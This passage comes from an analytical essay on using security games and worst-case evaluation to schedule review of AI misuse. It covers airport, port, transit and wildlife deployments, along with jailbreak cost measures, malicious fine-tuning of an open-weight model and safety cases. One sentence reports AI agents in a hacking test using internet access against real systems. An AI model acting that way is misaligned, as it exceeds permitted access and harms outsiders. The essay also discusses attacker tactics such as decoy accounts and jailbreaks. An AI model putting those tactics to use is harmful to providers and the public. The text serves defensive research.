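in any round to mislead it, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a delay of about 50 rounds reduces ε to 0.05. With γ = 0.99, the same result takes about 760 rounds, and an attacker who values the future as much as the present never has to stop lying. The defender also has to put up with an outdated schedule while it waits.

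### What misuse logs leave out

None of these papers uses records of AI misuse, but their assumptions suggest where a provider would run into trouble. An airport knows that someone has attacked it whether or not a guard was there, but an AI provider's misuse logs contain only what it caught, so it learns most slowly when it is losing the most. In the second test of the search, when hacking coverage is 0.821, the reviewer is on the pathogen queue only 18 per cent of the time. The provider would need 5.6 attacks on average to catch one pathogen request, and would lose about 46 in the process.

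Reading a random sample of stored requests would help. Balcan and colleagues designed a method for a defender who sees only targets, and it suits this kind of sampling because it needs to check just one chosen target at a time. But if one request in 100,000 is misuse, reviewers have to read a million requests to find about ten cases, and they have to recognise each one as misuse.

Each safeguard update also changes what attackers do. A new filter on hacking requests makes those requests less valuable to the thief and moves the switching point, so older records no longer predict the thief's behavior. If regret grows with √T and the provider has to restart learning every month, its total regret over a year is about 3.5 times what it would be if it learned all year without restarting.

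Cheap accounts make deception easier than it is in the models. Gan and colleagues' attacker has to keep up its pretence, but someone with many accounts can use some to shape the record and others to exploit the result. The decoy accounts don't need to succeed. A thief who wants reviewers to spend less time on hacking can send crude pathogen requests that are sure to attract attention, and lose only the accounts. Delay is also a weaker defence, because the person behind a short-lived account may be far more patient than the account's lifespan suggests.

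### Where learning should work

These problems are much smaller when abuse is frequent, each case does little damage and the provider soon learns what it missed. Payment fraud is a good example because a stolen card usually leads to a disputed charge, which reaches the provider even if its detectors flagged nothing. With thousands of cases a month, the provider can test a new rule on a small share of sign-ups, see the result before conditions change much, and absorb the loss if the rule is bad. Most fraudsters want money now and have little reason to give it up to influence next month's rules, though a large ring might do so.

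Blum and colleagues mention a similar case in public transport, where patrols try to deter passengers from travelling without a ticket. Each passenger estimates the risk from the last few days' patrols, and a learning method estimates how far back passengers remember. If the method's estimate is wrong, the operator loses some fares. An AI provider could similarly use data to set its checks on new accounts, while keeping the pathogen queue out of the experiment.

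## The record of security games at airports, ports and wildlife parks

Police, coast guards and park rangers have used security games since 2007, often in places where attacks are so rare that nobody can count how many a schedule prevents. A new schedule may work better than the old one mainly because it is harder to predict or puts more guards where an attack would do the most harm, rather than because of its attacker model.

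The two-queue example separates these effects. Suppose the provider used to review hacking requests one day and pathogen requests the next, and attackers had noticed. An attacker could then wait for a day when the queue it wanted to use was not being reviewed. The table compares that rotation with three random schedules.

| Schedule | Loss to the thief | Loss to the most harmful attacker |
|---|---|---|
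| Alternate days, no randomness | 4 | 10 |
| Coin toss each day | 2 | 5 |
| Odds weighted by the provider's losses (maximin) | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Odds weighted by the thief's payoffs (equilibrium) | 1 | 7.5 |

Tossing a coin halves both losses. Weighting the odds by the provider's own losses cuts the worst-case loss from 5 to 2.86, though the provider loses a little more to the thief. Only the equilibrium schedule relies on a prediction of what the attacker wants. Switching from the rotation to the equilibrium schedule would cut the provider's loss to the thief from 4 to 1, but a coin toss alone would achieve two-thirds of that reduction.

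### ARMOR at Los Angeles airport

ARMOR gives the airport police random schedules for checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for dog teams in the terminals. Pita and colleagues built it and, at the request of the police, modelled four types of attacker. Each type could strike one target or stay away. Airport security experts supplied the payoffs. According to *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020), these ultimately reflected how many lives an attack could take. The experts had detailed data on passenger numbers in each part of the airport at different times of day.

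*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes the schedule used before ARMOR. A single checkpoint stayed on one road all day, and the roads followed a fixed sequence that ignored the importance of nearby targets. Anyone who watched long enough could predict where it would be next. ARMOR moves checkpoints during the day and chooses their locations at random, so it would probably have been an improvement even with badly chosen payoffs.

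To measure what the game adds to randomising, Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR with a schedule that made every possible assignment equally likely. On one Friday, the uniform schedule scored −1.47 for the police with six dog teams, while ARMOR scored 1.37 with three teams and 4.50 with six.

These scores are calculated from the model's own payoffs and assume that attackers have exactly those payoffs and always choose the best response. ARMOR picks the schedule with the highest score under that assumption, so no other schedule with the same number of teams could have scored higher. In the two-queue game, a provider that divided its time equally would need one and a half reviewers to match one reviewer on the equilibrium schedule. But if the provider had slightly underestimated how much the thief values pathogen requests, the equal schedule would still limit the loss to 2, while the equilibrium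 schedule would fail badly.

Pita and colleagues also varied the mix of attackers, using two types for simplicity. The odds of placing each pair of checkpoints hardly changed as one type's share went from 10 to 90 per cent. This is reassuring about the schedule, but a defender can still lose more under the same schedule, as the provider did when the pathogen group's share rose.

Taylor and colleagues tested how the payoffs affect the schedules by multiplying the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedules for one and three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed slightly. Korzhyk and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect this, because in many games with one attacker type, coverage depends only on the attacker's payoffs. With several types, the police's losses have some influence, but changing the attackers' gains would have been more revealing.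 Taylor and colleagues accept that game models "can be quite sensitive to payoff noise", and that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule in arbitrary ways.

They also tested the assumption that attackers break ties in the defender's favour. With one to six dog teams, the police scored about the same whether attackers broke ties for them, against them or at random. This is probably because both sides' payoffs at the airport depended mainly on the damage from an attack, so their aims were close to opposite. If so, predicting what attackers want adds little to a schedule weighted by damage alone.

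### Seven gun finds and no control

In January 2009, police at ARMOR's checkpoints found firearms in seven stops, including 22 guns in one stop, and made five arrests. Taylor and colleagues call the record encouraging but not conclusive. That caution is fair, because they give no figure for the same month under the old schedule, and small counts vary a lot by chance. If the old schedule had led to an average of four such stops a month, seven or more would still have occurred in about one month in nine.

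The airport's security budget had also grown, so it had begun to run several checkpoints at once, which would find more guns under almost any schedule. A driver with a pistol in the car may never have thought about where the checkpoints were, so catching that driver is weak evidence about an attacker who studies the schedule before choosing a road.

If ARMOR works as intended, its main benefit is deterring attacks. To measure this, researchers would need to count attacks that never happened, which Taylor and colleagues consider generally impossible. Researchers also cannot count the weapons that got past the checkpoints. Taylor and colleagues considered switching ARMOR on and off on different days, but judged this "at best impractical and at worst unethical". They also suggested checking whether arrests at checkpoints had risen while arrests by other methods had not, but the police considered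 those figures too sensitive to release.

The remaining evidence is expert opinion. A senior officer told a congressional hearing that the airport had become safer, partly because of ARMOR, and Israeli transport security experts judged it a key part of the airport's defences. Officers could override the schedule but chose not to. This is good evidence that the police found ARMOR useful, but none of these people could tell whether real attackers had the payoffs the model assumed.

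Taylor and colleagues count it as a success when an attacker goes elsewhere, since the police have only one airport to protect. An AI provider using the same standard would count it as a success whenever a thief moved to a competitor.

### Air marshals

The Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed officers on US airliners. Its scheduling system, IRIS, assigns thousands of officers to tens of thousands of flights. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues, in *Security Applications*, report that a game of this size may need hundreds of thousands of parameters, far more than experts could supply one by one. They automated much of the process to reduce that number. The service began a pilot program for IRIS in October 2009 after an internal review. According to Perrault and colleagues, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) evaluated IRIS independently and found it useful, and the service was still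 using it in 2020.

Federal auditors have been less satisfied with the marshals' deployment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) that the service assigned marshals only partly on the basis of assessed risk. The report identified three ways to make better use of risk. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reported that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of passenger prescreening, checkpoint and baggage screening, and explosives-detection dogs, but none for the air marshals. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) also questioned the marshals' contribution in *FAMS' Contribution to Aviation Transportation Security is Questionable* (2017).

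These audits concern the marshals as a whole, and IRIS may still be the best way to schedule them. But without a measure of what marshals achieve, the agency can't measure how much a better schedule helps. The service's appropriation for 2023 was $735 million, according to GAO.

### Port patrols

The US Coast Guard uses a system called PROTECT to schedule patrol boats in ports and escorts for ferries. PROTECT models attackers with quantal response, which allows for attackers making some mistakes. The Coast Guard first tested PROTECT in Boston, where the system removed the patterns in the old schedules and sent more patrols to the most valuable sites.

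The Coast Guard later released some of its data, which Perrault and colleagues cite as evidence that patrols had become less predictable. The Coast Guard also reported more illicit activity in the port after the change, although it had added no boats or crews. This comparison is better than the one in Los Angeles, where the number of checkpoints rose at the same time. Still, the increase in reported crime is hard to interpret. Better patrols might have found more crime, or more crime might have occurred, and patrols that deterred criminals would have lowered the number.

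The Coast Guard also used mock attackers. Shieh, An and colleagues (2012) report in *PROTECT* that a team trained to think like an adversary judged deterrence in Boston to be stronger after the patrols changed than before. Such a team can notice that a patrol has stopped passing the same pier every morning. It is less useful for checking the payoffs because its members, like the people who set them, are estimating what a terrorist would want.

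Craig Baldwin, who managed the programme at the Coast Guard's research centre, said he thought an attack had become less likely "because now we have randomized patrols". He was speaking to USC Viterbi, the magazine of the engineering school where PROTECT's designers worked. According to the magazine, the Coast Guard randomises patrols at most of its 361 ports, only some of which used PROTECT. Comparing ports that only randomise with ports that use the game would help to show what the attacker model contributes.

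### Fare evaders in Los Angeles

People travel without a ticket every day, so the Los Angeles rail system gave researchers enough offenders to compare patrol schedules directly. Their first attempt failed because of delays, not attackers. Officers kept falling behind when trains ran late or a passenger needed medical help, which made the rest of the schedule useless. The researchers rebuilt the system, called TRUSTS, using a Markov decision process, so that the plan specified what officers should do next in any situation they might be in.

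In 2013, officers tested the new version against competing schedules over 21 days. Perrault and colleagues report that the officers caught significantly more evaders with the game's schedules. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes the trial as the largest field evaluation of security games in both length and number of officers, and adds that the competing schedules did worse even though they used real-time knowledge.

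This trial is the best direct field comparison of a security game with an alternative. But it measured how many evaders the officers caught, and a schedule that sends officers where evaders are common will catch more of them even if no passenger responds to the patrols. Few passengers could have learned the new odds in three weeks. The trial therefore supports the schedules but doesn't test the assumption that passengers study them.

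Over a longer period, the trial's measure, the number of evaders caught, could become misleading, because a schedule that deters more evasion can also produce fewer catches. If 50 of every 1,000 passengers travel without a ticket and officers check half of all passengers, they catch 25 evaders. If a better schedule raises the share checked to 60 per cent and, as a result, all but 20 of the evaders start paying, officers catch only 12.

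### Predicting poachers

Park rangers have far more data on attacks than airport police do. In Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, 60 rangers at one point patrolled almost 4,000 square kilometres. Rangers there remove more than a thousand snares a year and record where they found them. PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, divides a park into squares one kilometre across and uses records like these to predict poaching and plan patrols.

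The early versions used a behavioural model similar to SUQR, with features such as animal density, slope and past patrols. Perrault and colleagues say the model was "only partially successful" on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda. Very few squares had any recorded poaching, and rangers can miss snares, so poaching may also have occurred in squares where none was recorded.

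Later versions relied on more general machine learning. One trained a separate model for each level of patrol effort and combined their predictions, which improved accuracy. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues (2017) compared models similar to quantal response, which start from a theory of how poachers choose, with a collection of decision trees, which look for patterns by sorting squares with a series of simple questions. With enough records, the decision trees predicted poaching in the park better.

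In the first field test, rangers went to two areas that they had seldom patrolled but that the model rated as likely hotspots. In a month they found three sets of snares, a better result than in 91 per cent of earlier months. This is promising, but snares may build up in neglected areas, so rangers might have done well in other neglected areas too.

A longer test dealt with this problem by including areas where the model predicted little poaching. Over eight months, rangers went to 27 areas the model had rated high or low risk. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. Counting snares per kilometre matters because rangers who walk further usually find more.

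PAWS therefore provides the strongest field evidence that a defender can predict attackers. But the test checked a forecast of where the snares were, and a forecast can be accurate before poachers respond to it. PAWS also uses the forecast to plan patrols that maximise the number of snares rangers expect to find. To show that this planning helps, a trial would have to compare these patrols with a simpler plan, such as choosing at random among the high-risk squares, and run long enough for poachers to notice.

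### The claim of $100 million saved

In proposing security games for AI, Kim and colleagues write that the deployed systems have saved the US government more than $100 million, and they cite two papers. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (Farrow and von Winterfeldt, 2020) estimates the value of better airport patrols and better assignment of air marshals to international flights. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019) covers ten research products developed for the Coast Guard.

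Both papers are connected with CREATE, a research centre at the University of Southern California that also developed ARMOR and PROTECT. The Department of Homeland Security had asked the centre to work out the return on research it had funded. The table gives the estimates for the three systems from *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, a summary by von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022).

| System | Cost | Median net benefit |
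|---|---|---|
| IRIS (air marshals) | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |
| PROTECT (ports) | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR (Los Angeles airport) | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |

ARMOR and PROTECT together account for $64.5 million. IRIS makes up 89 per cent of the total, which would not pass $100 million without it. IRIS schedules air marshals, and in 2017 the TSA had no data on their effectiveness.

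The ARMOR estimate is the easiest to break down into its components. Maya (2019), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)*, puts the benefit at about $3.18 million a year for ten years. About $3.03 million of this, or 95 per cent, is pay that the airport saves by using two teams instead of four. The rest is the value of extra drug and weapon seizures, and the total includes nothing for attacks prevented. (Maya lists 15 extra drug seizures at $1,000 each but enters them as $130,000, an error that changes the total by less than 4 per cent.)

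A halving of staff is hard to reconcile with Taylor and colleagues' account, in which the airport ran more checkpoints after ARMOR arrived because its budget had increased. Both can be true if the airport would otherwise have needed twice as many teams for the same security. In that case, the $3.03 million is the estimated cost of teams the airport didn't have to hire, and its payroll may have gone up.

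Maya doesn't explain where the halving comes from. The ratio matches Pita and colleagues' comparison, where three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule outscored six on a uniform schedule. If that is the source, almost all of the estimated saving depends on the payoffs in the model. Maya's sensitivity chart varies the share of overtime, the years of use and the value of each seizure, but leaves the halving fixed.

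Maya classes PROTECT's benefit differently, as a reduction in vulnerability at the same cost, so the $35.5 million is a value placed on extra security. The figure covers six past years and four future ones, so some of the benefit had yet to occur when the centre calculated it.

Extra security is hard to value when nobody knows how likely an attack is. Farrow and von Winterfeldt argue that an analyst can still value a relative improvement "given the rationality assumption". This assumption is probably that an agency spends sensibly, so the last dollar it spends on patrols buys about a dollar's worth of security. If new software improves security as much as 10 per cent more patrols would, it is then worth roughly what those patrols would cost. The analyst doesn't have to guess the probability of an attack, but still has to estimate how much the software improves the patrols. Farrow and von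 Winterfeldt acknowledge that this estimate is very uncertain and try to bound the uncertainty with simulations.

The estimates may still be right that the benefits exceed the costs, because the systems cost so little that even a small improvement in security would pay for them. ARMOR, for example, cost $1.06 million, about a third of its estimated benefit for one year. But "saved" suggests money that someone has counted, and most of the total is an estimate of what better security is worth.

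### What the attacker models added

The case for randomising is strong, even though no deployment measured a fall in attacks. Schedules at Los Angeles airport and the port of Boston had patterns that an observer could learn, and the new systems removed them. Randomising also takes few resources and doesn't require knowing what attackers want.

Weighting the odds of covering each target by its value also has good support, though less of it comes from the field. The airport comparison shows a large gain over uniform schedules, but that gain was calculated with the model itself. The rail trial shows a gain with real offenders, but its design can't show how much came from checking where evaders are common and how much from anticipating their response. A defender usually knows its own losses better than an attacker's gains, so these weights are easier to check than a prediction of the attacker's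 behavior.

Field evidence clearly supports predicting attackers' behavior only in wildlife protection, where rangers had years of records and the successful models learned directly from them. None of the counter-terrorism deployments tested whether attackers had the payoffs that experts assigned to them. The evaluations of ARMOR also left out the most useful comparison, with a maximin schedule, which would have measured how much the attacker model adds. The standard plan did no better on average than maximin in the volunteer experiments that included it.

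### From patrols to AI providers

An AI provider's possible targets are harder to list than an airport's terminals and roads. Sorting requests into two queues helps, but a disguised hacking request that ends up in neither queue has zero coverage under any schedule.

Frequent attacks make testing much easier. Taylor and colleagues point out that a defender against fraud, unlike an airport, can compare several methods at once. For common kinds of misuse, an AI provider could likewise run two review schedules side by side on different groups of accounts.

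How long that takes depends on the number of cases. A provider would need about 430 catches under the old schedule and 520 under the new one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the new schedule catches 20 per cent more misuse. A large service might see that many fraud cases in a day. If it confirmed ten pathogen cases a year under the old schedule, the same trial would take 43 years. For pathogen requests, the provider, much like the airport, has too few attacks to learn from and cannot count the ones it deterred.

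The wildlife tests suggest a way to deal with incomplete feedback. Reviewers could read random samples of requests that a detector rates as high risk and low risk, and compare how much misuse they find per hour in each group. Like the test in 27 areas in Uganda, this would check the detector's ratings without requiring the provider to find every case of misuse.

The greatest difference between airports and AI deployment is how quickly attackers adapt. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues justify the Stackelberg model partly by the long planning cycles of terrorist organisations, and an airport may run for years without meeting an attacker who has adapted to its schedule. Someone misusing an AI model can adapt within minutes, so a short trial may capture only the period before attackers respond. Suppose the provider raises its hacking coverage from 0.50 to 0.82. Until the thief notices, the expected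 loss is 0.72 instead of 2, and the trial looks like a success. Once the thief switches to pathogen requests, the expected loss rises to 8.2.

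## When worst-case evaluation is the better choice

A provider that doesn't trust its prediction of the attacker can prepare for the worst attacker instead. To divide up protection, it can use the maximin plan, which assigns the reviewer to hacking requests 2/7 of the time because every other schedule has a higher worst-case loss. It can also test a safeguard with worst-case evaluation, which means judging the safeguard by how well it holds up against the strongest attacker within stated limits on skill, time and money.

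The maximin plan depends on such tests. Its worst-case loss of 2.86 assumes that the reviewer stops every pathogen request they see. Suppose expert testers can disguise these requests so well that the reviewer recognises only half of them. Under the maximin plan, a pathogen request then gets through with probability 2/7 + 5/7 × 1/2 = 9/14, and the worst-case loss rises to 6.43. The provider would do better to keep the reviewer on the pathogen queue permanently, for a worst-case loss of 5. If it had tested the reviewer only with poorly disguised requests, it would still believe the maximin plan's worst-case loss was 2.86.

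### The most pessimistic belief

In the two-type version of the example, a share q of attackers wants only pathogen work. When q is above 2/7, maximin does better than the equilibrium plan, but reviewing only pathogen requests does better than either. For every q, some other plan does at least as well as maximin on average, so the case for maximin depends on not knowing q.

If the provider knew q, the smallest loss it could achieve would be the equilibrium plan's 1 + 6.5q when q is below 2/7, which rises with q, and 4(1 − q) when q is above 2/7, which falls. The peak, at q = 2/7, is 20/7, or about 2.86, which is exactly the loss that maximin guarantees. Statisticians call the belief that q = 2/7 the least favourable prior, because a provider that holds it expects a larger loss, even with the best plan, than it would under any other belief about q.

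The two numbers match because maximin is also a Bayesian answer to the most pessimistic belief, q = 2/7. For any hacking coverage c up to 0.75, the expected loss is 4(1 − q) − (4 − 14q)c. At q = 2/7 the term in c disappears, so all these schedules, including maximin, have the same expected loss. Maximin is the only one that still limits the loss to 2.86 if the belief is wrong. Abraham Wald, who developed statistical decision theory in the 1940s, proved that this connection between maximin and Bayesian answers holds for a broad class of decisions.

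A critic of maximin would say that a provider using it acts as if two attackers in seven wanted pathogen work. If the true share, q, is 2 per cent, the equilibrium plan loses 1.13 per attack and maximin loses 2.86. A Bayesian would add that uncertainty about q doesn't justify maximin either. If q is equally likely to be 0 or 40 per cent, only the average of 20 per cent matters, and the equilibrium plan loses 2.3.

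The best reply is that q may depend on the plan. A provider that leaves its pathogen queue unreviewed three-quarters of the time gives people who want pathogen work a reason to use it. If they make up 20 per cent of attackers under the maximin plan but 30 per cent once people learn of the gap, the equilibrium plan loses 2.95. Brown and Cox objected to fixed attack probabilities for this reason, and their objection applies equally to fixed probabilities of attacker types.

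### Minimising regret

A provider may care less about how much it loses than about how much of that loss it could have avoided. Regret here is the provider's loss to a given attacker type minus the smallest loss it could have had if it had known the type. (In the learning methods, regret compared the loss over a whole series of attacks with the loss under the best single schedule.) In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret, a rule now called minimax regret.

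A provider that knew it faced a thief would lose 1, and one that knew it faced the pathogen group would lose 0. The two regrets are therefore 4(1 − c) − 1 and 10c, and they are equal when

3 − 4c = 10c, so c = 3/14.

| Plan | Hacking coverage | Loss to thief | Loss to group | Regret, thief | Regret, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.75 | 1.00 | 7.50 | 0 | 7.50 |
| Maximin | 0.29 (2/7) | 2.86 | 2.86 | 1.86 | 2.86 |
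| Minimax regret | 0.21 (3/14) | 3.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| Pathogen queue only | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |

Minimax regret gives hacking even less review than maximin does. The provider would lose at least 1 to a thief under any plan, and regret excludes that unavoidable loss.

Minimax regret depends awkwardly on the list of types. Suppose the provider adds an attacker who wants only hacking. At any coverage up to 0.75, this attacker does as much damage as the thief. But a provider that knew it faced this attacker could review hacking full time and lose nothing, so the regret is 4(1 − c), compared with 3 − 4c for the thief, and the minimax regret plan moves from 3/14 to 2/7. The provider would change its schedule because of an attacker who poses no new danger. The maximin plan doesn't change, which is an advantage for a defender that doubts its list.

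### Conditions that favour planning for the worst

Severe harm is the clearest reason to use maximin. If an unreviewed pathogen request causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, the maximin plan spends 99.6 per cent of the reviewer's time on that queue and loses at most 3.98. The equilibrium plan loses 1 if the attacker is a thief and 750 if the attacker is a member of the group. Compared with maximin, it can reduce the provider's loss by at most 2.98 but can increase it by as much as 746. The case for maximin is stronger still when harm is irreversible, because a low average loss doesn't make up for a single loss too large to recover from.

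A lack of attack data matters more when the harm is severe. A provider can be 95 per cent confident that the group's share is below 2/7 after identifying only nine attackers, if none of them belongs to the group. With a loss of 1,000, maximin overtakes the equilibrium plan when the group's share reaches 0.4 per cent, and the provider needs to identify about 750 attackers, again with none from the group. The attackers must also be a random sample, and banned accounts are not a random sample of attackers.

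Worst-case evaluation is also the better choice when attackers can easily probe a system or reuse successful attacks, because the best attacker then matters more than the typical one. Testers should therefore adapt their attacks to the safeguard they are testing, since a safeguard that stops every known attack may still fail against someone who studies it.

Maximin also suits a provider that doesn't know what its attackers want, because the calculation uses only the provider's own losses. Payment fraud meets few of these conditions, so planning for the worst fraudster would usually waste effort.

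### A target that hardly anyone can attack

Suppose the provider adds a third queue, for requests that would cause a loss of 1,000 but that only a handful of laboratories in the world could make use of. Maximin ignores how few they are. If y is the new queue's coverage and the pathogen queue gets the rest, the two losses are equal when

1,000(1 − y) = 10y, so y = 1,000/1,010.

The reviewer spends 99 per cent of their time on the new queue, 1 per cent on the pathogen queue and none on hacking. The worst-case loss is 9.90. The loss from hacking can never exceed 4, so reviewing it would not lower that maximum.

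The provider now loses 4 to a thief and 9.90 to a member of the pathogen group, up from 2.86 to each. If nine in ten ordinary attackers are thieves, the new plan is better on average only when more than about one attack in 570 targets the third queue. That is very unlikely for a target that hardly anyone could attack.

The obvious fix is to include attackers' ability in the loss. If only one attempt in 1,000 could succeed even without review, the expected loss from an attempt is 1, and maximin gives the third queue nothing. This brings a probability back into the plan, but it concerns what attackers can do rather than what they want, and a provider can investigate ability by testing. But the average covers many people who would always fail and a few laboratories that might always succeed, for which the loss is still 1,000. Someone has to decide which attackers are credible enough to plan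 for, and with maximin that decision can determine almost the whole schedule.

### The burden on everyone else

The maximin calculation leaves out legitimate users. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are misuse. A lenient filter stops 90 of the 100 and blocks 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests, or about 10,000. A strict filter stops 99 and blocks 2 per cent, or about 200,000. The strict filter stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 190,000 more legitimate ones, about 21,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. That tradeoff might be reasonable if the misuse involves pathogens, but it would be absurd for fake dating profiles. A test that measures only how well the filters stop attackers would rank the strict filter higher in both cases.

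The burden is smaller where harmful requests don't resemble ordinary work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that misuse with fewer benign applications may be easier to defend against without impeding beneficial uses. Hacking is a harder case because people who secure networks ask many of the same questions as people who break into them.

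Worst-case testing can also harm outsiders. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a hacking test in which the institute gave AI agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real systems. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, then resumed most of its work after tightening controls on internet access and adding real-time monitoring. Restricting access makes a test safer for outsiders, but the test then gives less evidence about what an attacker with full access could do.

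### OpenAI's worst-case study

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and the developer can't withdraw it if something goes wrong. The developer therefore has good reason to study the worst attacker before release. Developers had usually measured how often the released version refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained OpenAI's model gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. They then trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking.

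*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It also assumes that the attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. That limit is sensible, because someone who could build such a model would gain little from the release of gpt-oss.

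The modified model scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on every OpenAI test except one in biology, where it scored one point higher. On biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1. It gained little from the extra training in hacking, and no model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the level at which it would expect a model to meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat, and the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

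Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional hacking challenges. They point out that a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts while privately searching public code, but that needing so many would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The same model's worst case can therefore differ depending on whether the attacker's attempts are being monitored.

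Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model, because their training sets were small and their tools simple. An attacker might do better with more elaborate software. They did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so the comparison overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them. But the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks from the scores, because anyone misusing o3 has to get past OpenAI's monitoring each time, and a modified copy of gpt-oss runs without it.

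Comparing a model with existing ones also has a weakness that no single study can fix. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could together reach a dangerous level. Open models have kept advancing. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, leading open models in 2026 performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The same page reports an October 2026 study of a safeguard that removes dangerous data before open protein models are trained. The safeguard worked, but it may not survive further training, which a test of the released version alone would have missed.

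### How strong is the strongest attacker?

Every worst-case test assumes an attacker with some level of skill and some budget, so a useful test specifies both. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, and recommends naming the threat actors they have in mind and any assumptions they make. It then asks them to describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular retests and decide whether all this is enough. The retests matter because someone may find a new jailbreak soon after a good result.

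Results can depend heavily on the budget. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, examines the token budget, which limits how much computing an AI agent may use before the tester stops it. With 2.5 million tokens, the most capable models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they could complete tasks that take about 14 hours. Around 8 per cent of the institute's hacking tasks were out of reach until the budget passed 10 million tokens. If success is still rising when the test ends, it is a mistake to call the result the worst case, because it shows only the least that a determined attacker could do.

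The AI Security Institute's latest results concern much harder targets. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, which many thieves could afford.

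For these tests, the institute turned off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9 adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In the two-queue game, a result like this is evidence about the loss from an unreviewed hacking request, which the provider put at 4, but not about how often such requests escape review. If the provider raised its estimate of that loss to 10, the same as for a pathogen request, the maximin plan would divide the reviewer's time equally and the guaranteed loss would rise from 2.86 to 5.

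According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it had tested. A standard that required safeguards to withstand every attacker would have failed all these systems without showing which was better protected. The time needed to find the jailbreak was more informative. For biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. Protection was much weaker for other kinds of misuse and for some companies' models.

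The cost of breaking a model is another useful measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that in FAR.AI's cost comparison of four leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. That result applies only to the effort FAR.AI put in, and a richer or more patient attacker might still break those two models.

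### From an attacker's effort to a level of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could find out whether seven hours of an expert's time is enough to prevent harm. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's safety case is for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

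Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need. Skilled testers then try to get answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long they take. The developer tests account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the testers little time to look for jailbreaks. It then adds the time a real user would lose to bans. The result is a curve showing how much effort it takes to get a given number of answers.

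The next step estimates the risk. Let a be the expected number of attempts a year and D the damage from a successful one. Let f(t) describe how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected damage per year is then

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards reduce R by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker needs time t to get a certain number of answers from an unprotected model, and safeguards add time E. The attacker's chance of success at time t + E is then what it would have been at time t without safeguards.

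For example, suppose half of all attackers give up after 10 weeks and half after 30. Without safeguards, their chances of success are 1 per cent and 4 per cent, for an average of 2.5 per cent. If safeguards make everything take three times as long, the 30-week attackers get only as far as the 10-week attackers did before, so their chance falls to 1 per cent. If the 10-week attackers now have no chance, the average falls to 0.5 per cent. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to find the risk it adds.

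This method combines worst-case assumptions with predictions. It makes a worst-case assumption about skill by using testers who are better than most of the attackers they stand in for. But the developer has to rely on expert judgement to predict how many attackers there will be and how patient they are. Clymer and colleagues consider only novices with less than $30,000, so the developer needs a separate argument for well-funded groups. They also assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, which is the kind of assumption researchers use security games to question.

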